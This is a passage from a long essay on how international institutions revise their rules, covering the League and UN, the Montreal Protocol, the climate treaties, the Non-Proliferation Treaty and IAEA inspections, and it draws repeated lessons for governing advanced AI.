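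Recent reforms have followed the same pattern. In March 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres launched UN80, a programme to reduce costs, review the tasks that governments have given the UN and reorganize its agencies. The programme led to cuts in staff posts in the 2026 budget but does not change the veto. For decades, governments have discussed enlarging the Security Council without agreeing on who should get new seats.

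### What the lesson cost

White (2020), in *From Covenant to Charter*, argues that each organization was mainly a product of the war before it. The UN's timeline supports this, since the powers needed only 14 months from the opening of the Dumbarton Oaks talks to bring the Charter into force. The League's weakness had been obvious since at least 1933, but its members failed to correct it before the war. The amendments they opened for signature in September 1938, after the crises in Manchuria and Ethiopia, mostly removed the Covenant's references to the peace treaties. Those crises were smaller failures that could have served as warnings, much as some people hope a limited AI incident might, but they did not produce a stronger League.

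The war made revision possible partly because Germany, Italy and Japan, which had defied the League, had no say in replacing it in 1945. The war also persuaded the United States to join the United Nations. An AI system that drafted treaties in minutes could have shortened the 14 months, but it could not have removed the League's opponents or persuaded the United States to join.

There is a good case that governments learned from the League, since they corrected specific faults and none of the five permanent members has left the UN. It is harder to say whether the new rules prevented another world war, because the great powers also acquired nuclear weapons, which gave them a separate reason to avoid one. Leland Goodrich (1947), in *From League of Nations to United Nations*, observed that people at the UN were ready to dismiss the League as a failure and treat their own organization as unique.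 He thought the UN was a revised League, improved in some respects and possibly weaker in others.

Calling the whole process successful trial and error also leaves out those who did not get a second attempt. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined the League in 1921, but the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940, and they did not join the UN until 1991. If Germany and Japan had won the war, very different governments would have decided whether to create another organization and how to design it. The war was endurable for the world as a whole, in Bostrom's terms, partly because of who won and which weapons they had.

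Delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test, and most of them knew nothing about the bomb. By the time the Charter came into force in October, the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. The Charter's designers had spent years correcting the mistakes of the 1930s, but a technology they had not planned for made another world war far more dangerous while governments were still ratifying their work. The five permanent members of the Security Council can still block any change to their own powers. A war big enough to end that control, as the Second World War ended the League, would probably be nuclear, and the survivors might be unable to hold another founding conference.

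## The ozone and climate treaties, which were written to be revised

The countries that negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 knew too little about ozone depletion to set lasting rules, so they agreed on a modest first step and included procedures in the treaty for revising it. They tightened the main rule twice in just over five years without waiting for a disaster to expose its flaws, whereas governments replaced the League of Nations only after it had failed to prevent a world war. The climate treaties also provide for revision, but governments have revised them much more slowly, and greenhouse gases have continued to accumulate.

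### From a first cut to a ban

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, a part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In the early 1970s scientists began to suspect that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and aerosol cans and as solvents because they react with almost nothing. This stability also lets them survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone.

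American consumers reacted quickly. US sales of aerosol cans fell by 25 percent in 1975, and regulators soon banned most CFC aerosols (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel 2013, *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*). Attempts at an international ban failed for a decade. European manufacturers suspected that their American rivals already had substitutes and wanted a ban for commercial advantage. In fact DuPont, a leading American producer, stopped developing substitutes in 1981 because they would not have been profitable. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to research and cooperation but not to specific cuts.

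By 1987 scientists had found an ozone hole over Antarctica, though they had not yet proved that CFCs caused it. American industry had also accepted a limit on the growth of CFC emissions. That September, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries only to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by the late 1990s. Within months, measurements from Antarctica had tied the hole to chlorine. Halving production would not have been enough, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and chlorine would have kept building up. The parties brought the deadlines forward in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992.

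| Meeting | Required cuts in the main CFCs in developed countries, from 1986 levels |
|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, 20 percent from mid-1993, 50 percent from mid-1998 |
| London, June 1990 | 50 percent from 1995, 85 percent from 1997, 100 percent from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75 percent from 1994, 100 percent from 1996 |

Developing countries could delay their cuts by ten years but had to end production and consumption of CFCs by 2010. In London the parties also set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying.

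The first revision took three and a half years, from the signing of the protocol to March 1991, when the London limits took effect. GATT members took 47 years to remove the losing side's veto over trade rulings.

### How the parties change the rules

At least every four years, expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of replacing the controlled chemicals. Hundreds of scientists contributed to the latest scientific assessment, by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page on the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The parties meet every year and use these assessments to decide whether the controls need to change.

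The parties change the limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers by adopting an adjustment. It binds every party about six months after the official notice goes out, and no parliament has to ratify it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, as long as it includes most of the developed countries and most of the developing ones. A single government therefore cannot block an adjustment the way the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. As of July 2026, the parties had never held a vote under the protocol, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026).

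Adding a new group of chemicals takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London amendment, which added ten more CFCs and two solvents, took about two years to come into force.

Governments had reasons to accept rules that others could later tighten. The protocol restricts trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would have trouble buying them. Parties can also ask for exemptions for essential uses that have no substitute, as they did for CFCs in asthma inhalers during the 1990s. Airlines still use old stocks of halon 1301, another ozone-depleting chemical, to put out fires on aircraft because nobody has found an effective alternative.

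### Committees that tested the substitutes

Atmospheric scientists could tell governments which chemicals to restrict, but not how quickly industry could replace them. Companies knew more about how long replacement would take, but had reasons to exaggerate the difficulty. The parties dealt with this through Technical Options Committees, each of which works out the feasible substitutes for an industrial sector or group of uses. Their findings largely determine how fast restrictions can apply. If a committee turns down a request for an exemption, it has to explain why and advise the applicant on how to manage without one.

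De Búrca and colleagues describe how this worked for solvents, one of the sectors where observers least expected progress. The solvents committee found that AT&T and a small firm had developed a harmless cleaner for circuit boards from terpenes, a group of chemicals that electronics companies had ignored. On a site visit, committee experts saw a German machine that soldered parts in a low-oxygen chamber, so the parts needed less cleaning. Companies agreed to buy the machine and share reports on improvements. The halons committee, mostly military and civilian fire-fighting experts, found ways to test equipment without releasing the gas.

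Formal members came from regulators, standard-setting bodies and industries that used the chemicals. A company that cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, for example, had no particular reason to prefer them to another method that worked. Chemical producers joined the working groups but could not be formal members, which reduced the risk that they would control the results.

Hardly anyone had planned for the committees to become so important. Two prominent supporters of the protocol, Abram and Antonia Handler Chayes, had expected environmental treaties to need a strong central staff, but the ozone treaties' secretariat had only six to eight programme officers, who mainly collected and passed on information.

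### The ozone treaties in 2026

The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but the atmosphere is recovering much more slowly. NOAA (2026) reported that unusual weather made the Antarctic ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 level. The 2025 hole had been among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), a bulletin from the UN's weather agency. Governments corrected their first target within a few years, but the damage will take most of a century to repair. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

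Some of the substitutes were mistakes too. Industry replaced CFCs partly with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and later with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not threaten the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties took more than two decades to start correcting this side effect of the CFC phase-out. In Kigali in 2016, they amended the protocol to reduce HFCs as well. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

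The treaties rely on measurements of the air to check what governments report. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although production should have ended everywhere by 2010. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. There is still a similar gap for HFC-23, one of the most potent greenhouse gases under the protocol. Atmospheric measurements imply 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes more emissions than reports and estimates from industry can explain, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). In November 2026 the parties responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. According to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global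 monitoring network shrinks* (2026), the existing network is shrinking, and the WMO has warned that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

Funding has also fallen. In July 2026 the protocol's technology panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. Donors replied that earlier estimates had been too high and had left money unspent. In November the parties settled on $695 million, down from $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Almost half of the new total was left over from previous years.

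The protocol still does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. Leaks of these chemicals, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The protocol also does not cover nitrous oxide, which destroys ozone and comes largely from farming. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed an expert assessment of the gas but withdrew the proposal after consultations in the African Group proved incomplete. Several other developing countries argued that their agriculture depended on the gas. The revision procedures are the same as in 1990, but the parties use them more cautiously when a change would affect farmers instead of refrigerator makers.

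### The theory of experimentalist governance

The lawyers Gráinne de Búrca and Charles Sabel and the political scientist Robert Keohane treat the Montreal Protocol as a model for other problems that governments do not fully understand. De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, define the design by five elements:

1. The people and organizations with a stake in a problem discuss it and broadly agree that it exists.
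2. They agree on a framework with open-ended goals.
3. People closer to the problem decide how to pursue the goals and can adapt them to local conditions.
4. These people continually report their results, and their peers review them.
5. The participants regularly reconsider the goals and methods in light of the reviews.

An arrangement has to have all five to count. In the ozone case, countries agreed that the chemicals threatened the ozone layer, but not on how great the danger was or whether substitutes would work. Industry working groups and national ozone offices looked for solutions, the expert panels reviewed the results, and the parties changed the rules.

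These arrangements often depend on a penalty default, an outcome that every party dislikes and that follows if they fail to cooperate. Before the Montreal negotiations, the United States could plausibly have restricted trade in CFCs on its own, so hesitant countries preferred to help write the rules. Later, former communist countries risked losing financial support if they did not comply. Consumers could also impose a similar penalty, for example by boycotting goods made in sweatshops.

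De Búrca and colleagues suggest four conditions under which the design is likely to work:

- Governments cannot write a complete set of rules and check that everyone follows them.
- Disagreement over basic principles does not paralyse them.
- Companies, campaign groups and other organizations outside government help to set the agenda or solve the problem.
- Important parties are willing to cooperate, or others can threaten them with a penalty default if they are not.

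They offer these as hypotheses without testing them. They say the design is unlikely to thrive when there is serious conflict over who gains and who loses, when no penalty default is available or effective, or when the costs of a poor response are "high and irreversible". Their 2013 article states the last condition as a requirement that the issue not be one of "high politics", where governments control the decisions directly and mistakes are very costly. Its example is nuclear weapons during the Cold War, for which governments negotiated detailed treaties and monitored compliance.

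Some organizations have copied the design without getting the benefits. The International Labour Organization tried to set broad standards and bring campaign groups into its reviews, but employers' associations and trade unions had a veto over policy and could not agree. The International Monetary Fund and World Bank asked poor countries to write their own poverty strategies, but officials at both institutions were already convinced they knew the answer and took little interest in what countries reported.

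De Búrca and colleagues call such cases "pseudo-experimentalist" and warn readers not to count them against the theory. This makes the theory hard to test. If researchers treat failure as evidence that an arrangement was not truly experimentalist, the remaining examples will look successful whether or not the design helped. A fairer test would classify arrangements by their written rules before anyone knew the results.

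### Would the design work for advanced AI?

Advanced AI easily meets the condition that governments cannot write complete rules, because the abilities of AI systems change from one model to the next and developers usually know more about them than regulators do. This is a reason to revise rules often, and the European Union's AI Act already has provisions for updating it. But revision depends on good information, and AI is harder to monitor than CFCs. CFCs that leak from a factory eventually spread through the atmosphere, where scientists in other countries can measure them. Secretly training an AI model would leave less direct evidence, such as electricity use and chip purchases.

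Governments can agree on principles more easily for some parts of the AI problem than for others. Most of them do not want terrorists to use AI to make biological weapons, and they would benefit from hearing about each other's accidents. They could also try different safety rules and compare the results. They are much less likely to agree on who should have the most powerful systems. If a lead in AI brings lasting military and economic power, any limit on development will help some countries and hurt others. Peer review cannot settle that conflict, because governments would want different things even if they agreed on all the facts.

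Organizations outside government could help with AI as they did with ozone. Hospitals, banks and other customers want reliable tools, and they might test safer systems much as electronics companies tested new solvents. Independent researchers could review the results. But few people outside the leading AI companies can study the most advanced models closely before release, so reviewers might have to rely on the companies that the rules are supposed to restrain. The ozone committees had more independent experts to choose from.

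A penalty default for AI might be the loss of access to advanced chips or to a large market. That could influence a company or a smaller country, but it would work much less well against the United States or China, which would have to threaten each other. In the 1980s the country that threatened trade restrictions also wanted stricter rules. If the leading AI power opposed limits, other countries would have little to threaten it with. A shared fear of losing control of AI could also push the United States and China to agree, but only if leaders in both countries believed their own side would lose control too.

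These conditions favour using the design for limited problems, such as safety testing, accident reporting and rules for particular industries. They count against relying on it for military AI or a race to build superintelligence, which are matters of high politics. The limit on irreversible harm is even stricter, because experimentalist governance uses bad results to improve the rules, and participants have to survive those results and keep the power to change the rules. To prevent unrecoverable failures, governments would need to agree on firm limits beforehand, and could then experiment within them.

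### Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris

Like the Vienna Convention on ozone, the UN climate convention of 1992 set no binding limits on emissions. In 1997 governments added the Kyoto Protocol, which required developed countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no binding targets. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Kyoto took more than seven years to come into force, compared with 16 months for the Montreal Protocol.

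Governments tried to agree on a broader successor in Copenhagen in 2009 and failed. In Paris in 2015, they stopped trying to negotiate each country's target. Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years, and each pledge is supposed to go further than the last. Governments also review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake". They finished the first in December 2023, eight years after the Paris conference. It was meant to inform the pledges due in early 2025, but most countries missed that deadline.

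On paper, this looks like experimentalist governance. Charles Sabel, one of the theory's originators, and David Victor, who studies climate policy, welcomed the change in *Making the Paris Process More Effective* (2016) but argued that Paris lacked the institutions that had made learning possible under the Montreal Protocol. They thought negotiators had wrongly assumed that a single comprehensive treaty was always best. Such a treaty works when governments know what they want and what they can deliver, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated limits on nuclear arms. With climate change, governments did not know which policies would work or how much they would cost. A cautious government in that position may prefer no agreement to a promise it might be unable to keep.

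Letting countries choose their own policies avoids this problem, but Sabel and Victor argued that nobody would learn much unless others examined the results. They called the first pledges a "grab bag of promises and visions" and saw no system emerging for countries to check which were being carried out. They wanted governments to report policies that might fail as well as those they expected to succeed. The UN climate talks work by consensus, so a few governments could block serious reviews. Sabel and Victor therefore suggested that the United States, China and the European Union volunteer policies for review outside the UN process. Smaller groups of countries and companies could work on single problems, such as deforestation for palm oil, and pass on what they learned. Sabel and Victor also wanted countries to experiment with trade measures against those that made too little effort, which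 would supply the missing penalty default.

Governments have since built some of this. Since 2024 countries have had to report their progress every two years. Technical experts review the reports but are not allowed to judge whether a country's pledge is adequate. In 2026 the European Union began imposing a carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement, which gives exporters a reason to cut emissions. The Paris Agreement itself has no comparable penalty, and the United States left it for a second time in January 2026.

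### Was ozone simply the easier problem?

The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni replied to Sabel and Victor that ozone was the politically easier problem. If so, better institutions might not have produced the same results for climate.

CFCs were easier to replace than fossil fuels are. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which were a small part of their business, and they could sell the substitutes too. People who bought a refrigerator without CFCs hardly noticed the difference. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and some governments depend on them for most of their revenue. Oil companies cannot replace their reserves with another product as easily as DuPont could replace a refrigerant. These companies and governments stand to lose from any effective climate policy, however well its designers have tested it.

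Sabel and Victor answer that the ozone problem looks easy mainly in retrospect. In 1987 nobody knew how quickly industry could replace CFCs or what this would cost in developing countries, and the technical committees helped to find out. The solvents case supports them, since companies had overlooked a substitute that the committee then helped to spread. But DuPont changed its position and the United States threatened trade restrictions before the committees existed. The institutions probably explain the speed of the phase-out better than they explain why governments agreed to start it.

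In this respect, the leading AI companies are more like oil companies than like DuPont. Advanced AI is the main product for some of them, so a strict limit would threaten their whole business. A technical committee that found a safer way to build equally capable systems could win their support, as the ozone committees won over electronics firms. If safety required them to build less capable systems or to wait, a committee could only measure how much they would lose.

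### When harm builds up faster than the rules change

The Kyoto Protocol shows how a revision can take effect too late to matter. In December 2012 governments adopted an amendment with new targets for 2013 to 2020. The amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties and came into force on 31 December 2020, the day the targets expired. Some countries had followed the targets voluntarily, but nobody had been legally bound by them.

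Delay does lasting harm because carbon dioxide accumulates, and part of what a power station emits today will still be in the air centuries from now. Annual emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2024, so each round of pledges started from a worse position than the last. Countries also built power stations, factories and roads that they expected to use for decades, which made later cuts more expensive. Governments can still change the rules, but because of this gradual lock-in, new rules can no longer achieve what earlier ones might have.

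CFCs also accumulate, and the original Montreal target was too weak to stop the buildup. The weak target did limited harm because the parties replaced it before the first required reduction took effect in 1993. The ozone layer was thinning over decades, so a revision cycle of three and a half years was fast by comparison.

A fast AI transition would reverse that advantage. If a century of technological change took ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely, expert assessments made every four years would have the equivalent of forty years of change between them. The panels would have to report about every five months to match the pace of the ozone treaties. AI could help them write the reports and search for substitutes. But to revise the Montreal Protocol, its parties also needed factory trials, the agreement of almost every government, and a few years in which a weak first target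 did little damage, and AI could not speed up all of these.

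## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its fixed 25-year term

The ozone treaties included procedures for tightening their rules. The governments that negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the 1960s were also unsure how their rules would work, but they gave the treaty an end date. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to keep it. This made it a finite-duration agreement, which the parties renew, renegotiate or drop on a set date. A government that would refuse a permanent treaty may accept one for a trial period. In 1995 the members made the NPT permanent without changing its text, and they have not agreed on the results of any review since 2010.

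### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was far more ambitious than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a new UN commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

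The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons before setting up controls, and it refused to give up its veto. The American plan would have let the United States keep its monopoly while inspectors examined Soviet territory, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

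Governments signed the NPT in 1968. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) reports that the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that year that there could be as many as 28 nuclear powers.

The world survived the delay, but governments could no longer solve the problem by disarming one country, as Baruch's plan would have had to do in 1946. By the time they negotiated the NPT, five countries had nuclear weapons and none would give them up, so the negotiators wrote a treaty intended to keep that number from growing.

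### Why American allies wanted an end date

The NPT allows five countries to have nuclear weapons because they tested one before 1967. These countries promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and agree to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957. In return, they get access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

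The first American and Soviet drafts of the treaty had no end date. According to Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, some of the strongest objections came from allies of the United States. West Germany feared that its industry would fall behind in nuclear technology. Italy worried about the balance of power in Europe, where Britain and France would keep their nuclear weapons. Japanese power companies expected inspections to be expensive because plants might have to shut down for them. Some allies also relied on American protection and did not want to forgo nuclear weapons for longer than their alliance might last.

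Roberto Caracciolo, Italy's representative at the talks, compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst as conditions changed. Switzerland argued that nuclear science was developing too quickly and unpredictably for governments to commit themselves forever. It also thought that countries without nuclear weapons should not bind themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own arsenals.

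Supporters of a permanent treaty had a serious objection to an end date. If countries knew when the treaty would expire, they might feel pressure to have nuclear weapons ready by then. Supporters also thought other disarmament agreements would need a lasting treaty to build on.

Koremenos attributes the disagreement to how much each side could lose. The nuclear powers risked little, because at worst they would find that their weapons were useless and a waste of money. A country without nuclear weapons might find that it had given up its best defence while its enemies kept or acquired nuclear weapons. The two groups might therefore want treaties of different lengths even if they expected the same average benefit.

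Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, except for countries that gave six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit. West Germany wanted a term of only five to ten years. The final text called for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Members would review the treaty every five years. Onderco cites the diplomat Mohamed Shaker's explanation that 25 years was chosen because the nuclear era had lasted about that long.

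### The decision of 1995

By 1995 America's allies had dropped their objections. Trade in civilian nuclear technology had grown, France and West Germany had become major suppliers, and European integration had gone ahead despite the treaty's unequal treatment of European countries. Nobody had found a worthwhile peaceful use for nuclear explosions, a benefit some countries had feared losing. Koremenos treats these results as evidence that governments had learned how the treaty worked.

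But the allies had other reasons to change their minds. Onderco notes that the United States had reassured them with conventional military aid and promises of protection, and that nuclear weapons had become less desirable to Europeans. Some of what looked like learning about the treaty was therefore a response to the American support that came alongside it.

The main opposition in 1995 came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, which complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Its members considered several alternatives to a permanent treaty. One was a series of fixed terms, with the treaty lapsing at the end of each term unless its parties voted to continue it. Another was a series of fixed terms that would renew automatically unless the parties voted to stop. A third made the extension conditional on progress towards disarmament.

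The United States campaigned to make the treaty permanent and succeeded without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers agreed to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, strengthen the treaty's reviews, and support a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Canada had argued that a permanent treaty would hold the nuclear powers permanently to their promise to disarm. Making the treaty permanent also took away the other members' strongest means of enforcing that promise, the threat to let the treaty expire.

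### A model of learning from experience

Koremenos built a mathematical model to explain when governments choose a trial period. Two countries make an agreement that produces a known total gain, *g*, in each period. Country 1 expects a share of *m*, which leaves *g − m* for country 2. The true split differs from this by an amount *e*, which stays the same for as long as the agreement lasts but which neither country knows at the start. Random events, *u*, also affect each country in every period. Their results are:

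- Country 1: *m + e + u₁*
- Country 2: *g − (m + e) + u₂*

Each country sees its total result but not how much each cause contributed. Suppose two governments pay equally for a research programme, and one country's economy then grows faster than expected. That country may have benefited more from the new technology than its partner did, or it may have had a good harvest. The technology's effect persists while harvests vary, so the governments can gradually tell the two apart. Without random variation, they could do so after one period.

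The countries can sign one agreement for two periods, or sign one for a single period and then renegotiate. If they renegotiate, they use what they have learned to restore the split of the gains they originally expected. In the research example, the country that had gained more would pay a larger share of the costs. Renegotiating takes resources, so they will plan to do it only if the benefit is greater.

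Both countries are risk-averse, which means that an unexpected loss hurts them more than an equal gain helps them. At the start, neither knows which of them will do better, so each values the chance to correct an uneven split later. The model makes two main predictions:

1. The more uncertain the split, the more likely the countries are to choose a short agreement followed by renegotiation.
2. The more noise there is, the less likely they are to do so, because experience tells them less.

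This example uses invented numbers, not Koremenos's. An agreement gives two countries a combined gain of 100 in each of two periods. The gain is equally likely to split 70:30 or 30:70, and the second period will repeat the first period's split unless the countries renegotiate. Each country values an amount *x* at √*x*, so each extra unit is worth slightly less to it than the last.

Without renegotiation, the average value of the second period to each country is (√70 + √30) ÷ 2, or about 6.92. A guaranteed 47.9 units would be worth the same, because √47.9 is about 6.92. Resetting the split to 50:50 guarantees each country 50 units, so the reset is worth up to about 2.1 units to each.

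| Possible splits | How often experience reveals the true split | Most that resetting is worth to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 70:30 or 30:70 | Always | 2.1 |
| 90:10 or 10:90 | Always | 10 |
| 70:30 or 30:70 | Half the time | 1.0 |
| 90:10 or 10:90 | Half the time | 4.9 |

If each country lost 1.5 units by renegotiating, they would plan to renegotiate in the first case but not in the third. With the more extreme splits, renegotiating would be worth that loss even if noise hid the truth half the time.

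When Koremenos extends the model beyond two periods, more noise also leads countries to wait longer before they renegotiate. This fits the NPT. Governments were very uncertain about who would gain from the treaty, so they had a reason to want a trial, but they would need years to separate its effects from everything else that affected their security and economies. Koremenos acknowledges that one case cannot test the predictions.

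The model's implications for a fast AI transition are less clear. Governments would probably be very unsure who would gain from an agreement on AI, which favours a short first term. But the economy, military technology and AI itself would all be changing at once, so governments would also find it hard to tell what the agreement had caused, which favours a long term. At the tenfold pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, 25 years of change would fit into two and a half years, but governments might not be able to interpret the results ten times faster.

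### Testing the model on other treaties

Koremenos later drew a random sample of 234 agreements, dating from 1925 to 2004, from the UN's treaty register. They covered economics, the environment, human rights and security. To avoid bias, one group of coders judged the problems each agreement faced, including how uncertain its consequences were, while another recorded its design. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) reports that 60 percent of the agreements involved high uncertainty and that the data strongly support her prediction that such agreements are more likely to have end dates.

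Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* reports that more than 80 percent of the economic agreements it studied had end dates, as did just over half of the environmental ones. Koremenos's earlier *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) also found that governments used end dates more when they were more risk-averse, and less when negotiating was more costly.

The coffee trade shows how a series of short agreements can keep countries cooperating. In 1962 exporting and importing countries agreed on export quotas to raise and stabilize the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers wanted room for the growth they expected. The countries agreed to a limited term and changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent over that time.

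These findings show when governments write end dates into agreements, but not whether they later use experience to improve the terms. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) tested whether they do, using treaties in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Almost all of these treaties allow either country to leave or renegotiate after an initial period, usually ten years. Many let a foreign investor take a government to arbitration, and such a case may show the government how much a vague promise restricts its policies. South Africa, for example, reconsidered its treaties after European investors challenged its rules on black ownership in mining.

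Haftel and Thompson followed 2,043 treaties that came into force since 1962 to see which ones governments had renegotiated by 2010. They used three statistical methods and controlled for the age of the treaty, changes of government and other possible causes. In their main model, governments would renegotiate about 15 percent of treaties within thirty years if neither country had recently faced a claim from an investor, and about 25 percent if there had been at least three claims in the previous three years.

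Governments learned mostly from their own cases. They were no more likely to renegotiate when claims increased around the world or when their neighbours renegotiated. This weakens the hope that an AI accident in one country would lead others to correct their rules. The comparison is imperfect because a large AI accident would get far more attention than an investment dispute, but governments had an obvious financial reason to study other countries' cases and apparently made little use of them.

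Most treaties that are easy to reopen still go unchanged. Thompson, Broude and Haftel's *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* counts about 300 investment agreements that countries have renegotiated or ended, out of more than 3,000. Some governments may have been satisfied with the agreements they left unchanged, but an end date or exit clause evidently does not guarantee a revision.

### What the model leaves out

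The model's largest omission is changes in bargaining power. Koremenos assumes that when the first agreement ends, the countries have the same relative bargaining power as at the start, so they can return to the split they first expected. She recognizes that a country that gained more than expected might demand a better deal. Adding this to the model would make renegotiation less valuable, because it would no longer fully correct an uneven result, but she expects the two predictions to hold.

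Her assumption is reasonable when an agreement is small compared with the economies involved, or when two countries have many agreements whose surprises roughly cancel out. It would be much less reasonable for an agreement on advanced AI, because a country that had pulled ahead by the end date could refuse to restore the original terms. The weaker country would then have learned from the trial period how much it was losing, but could do little about it.

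Evidence from real agreements is mixed. Brazil lost part of its coffee quota as African producers grew, so a change in strength does not always prevent renegotiation and may cause it. Haftel and Thompson found that changes in the income gap between two countries did not affect whether they renegotiated an investment treaty. Later research on investment treaties found that weaker countries were better able to renegotiate or leave when their bargaining position improved.

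The model also has only two countries, while the NPT has 191 members, and renegotiating usually gets harder as the number of parties grows. It assumes the total gain is known, although Koremenos argues that dropping this assumption would not change her predictions. Both countries also always reach a second period. The first agreement may disappoint them but cannot destroy either one, so the model does not cover unrecoverable failures.

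### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Countries in the model can learn from their own results, but a country in the NPT could not tell that way whether a neighbour was secretly building a bomb, so it had to rely on the IAEA's inspectors. Under the standard inspection agreement of 1971, each government declared its nuclear material and the inspectors checked that none had gone missing. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection if it suspected that a government had left something out, but it had never used this power to search an undeclared site.

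Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found its declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make a weapon from reactor fuel that the IAEA had been inspecting.

Inspectors uncovered the secret work in 1991, after a coalition led by the United States had driven Iraq out of Kuwait and the Security Council had ordered Iraq to open its sites. Critics had warned that the inspections were weak since at least 1981, when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, but governments agreed on major changes only once they had proof.

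In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries can add to their existing safeguards agreements. A country that accepts it has to report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only a day's notice, and take dust samples to check for traces of undeclared nuclear material.

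It took 26 years to get from the standard agreement of 1971 to the Additional Protocol of 1997, but governments spent only six of those years correcting the problem after the discovery in Iraq. In the GATT, by contrast, they had known about the losing side's veto for decades and kept it. In the nuclear case, better detection could have saved more time than faster negotiation. An AI agreement would have the same weakness as the 1971 agreement if inspectors visited only the data centres that governments had declared.

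Governments learned from Iraq's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, partly through luck. The coalition went to war over Kuwait, and its victory led to the inspections. If Iraq had waited a few more years before invading, other countries might have learned of the programme from a nuclear test.

The correction is also incomplete, because the Additional Protocol is voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but Iran applied it for several years and then stopped in 2021. Governments could have made the protocol compulsory by amending the NPT, but they have never amended the treaty. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the members, including all five nuclear powers and every member of the IAEA's board.

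### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let IAEA inspectors check its declared material until 1992. The inspectors soon found evidence that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal while it negotiated with the United States. It left in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

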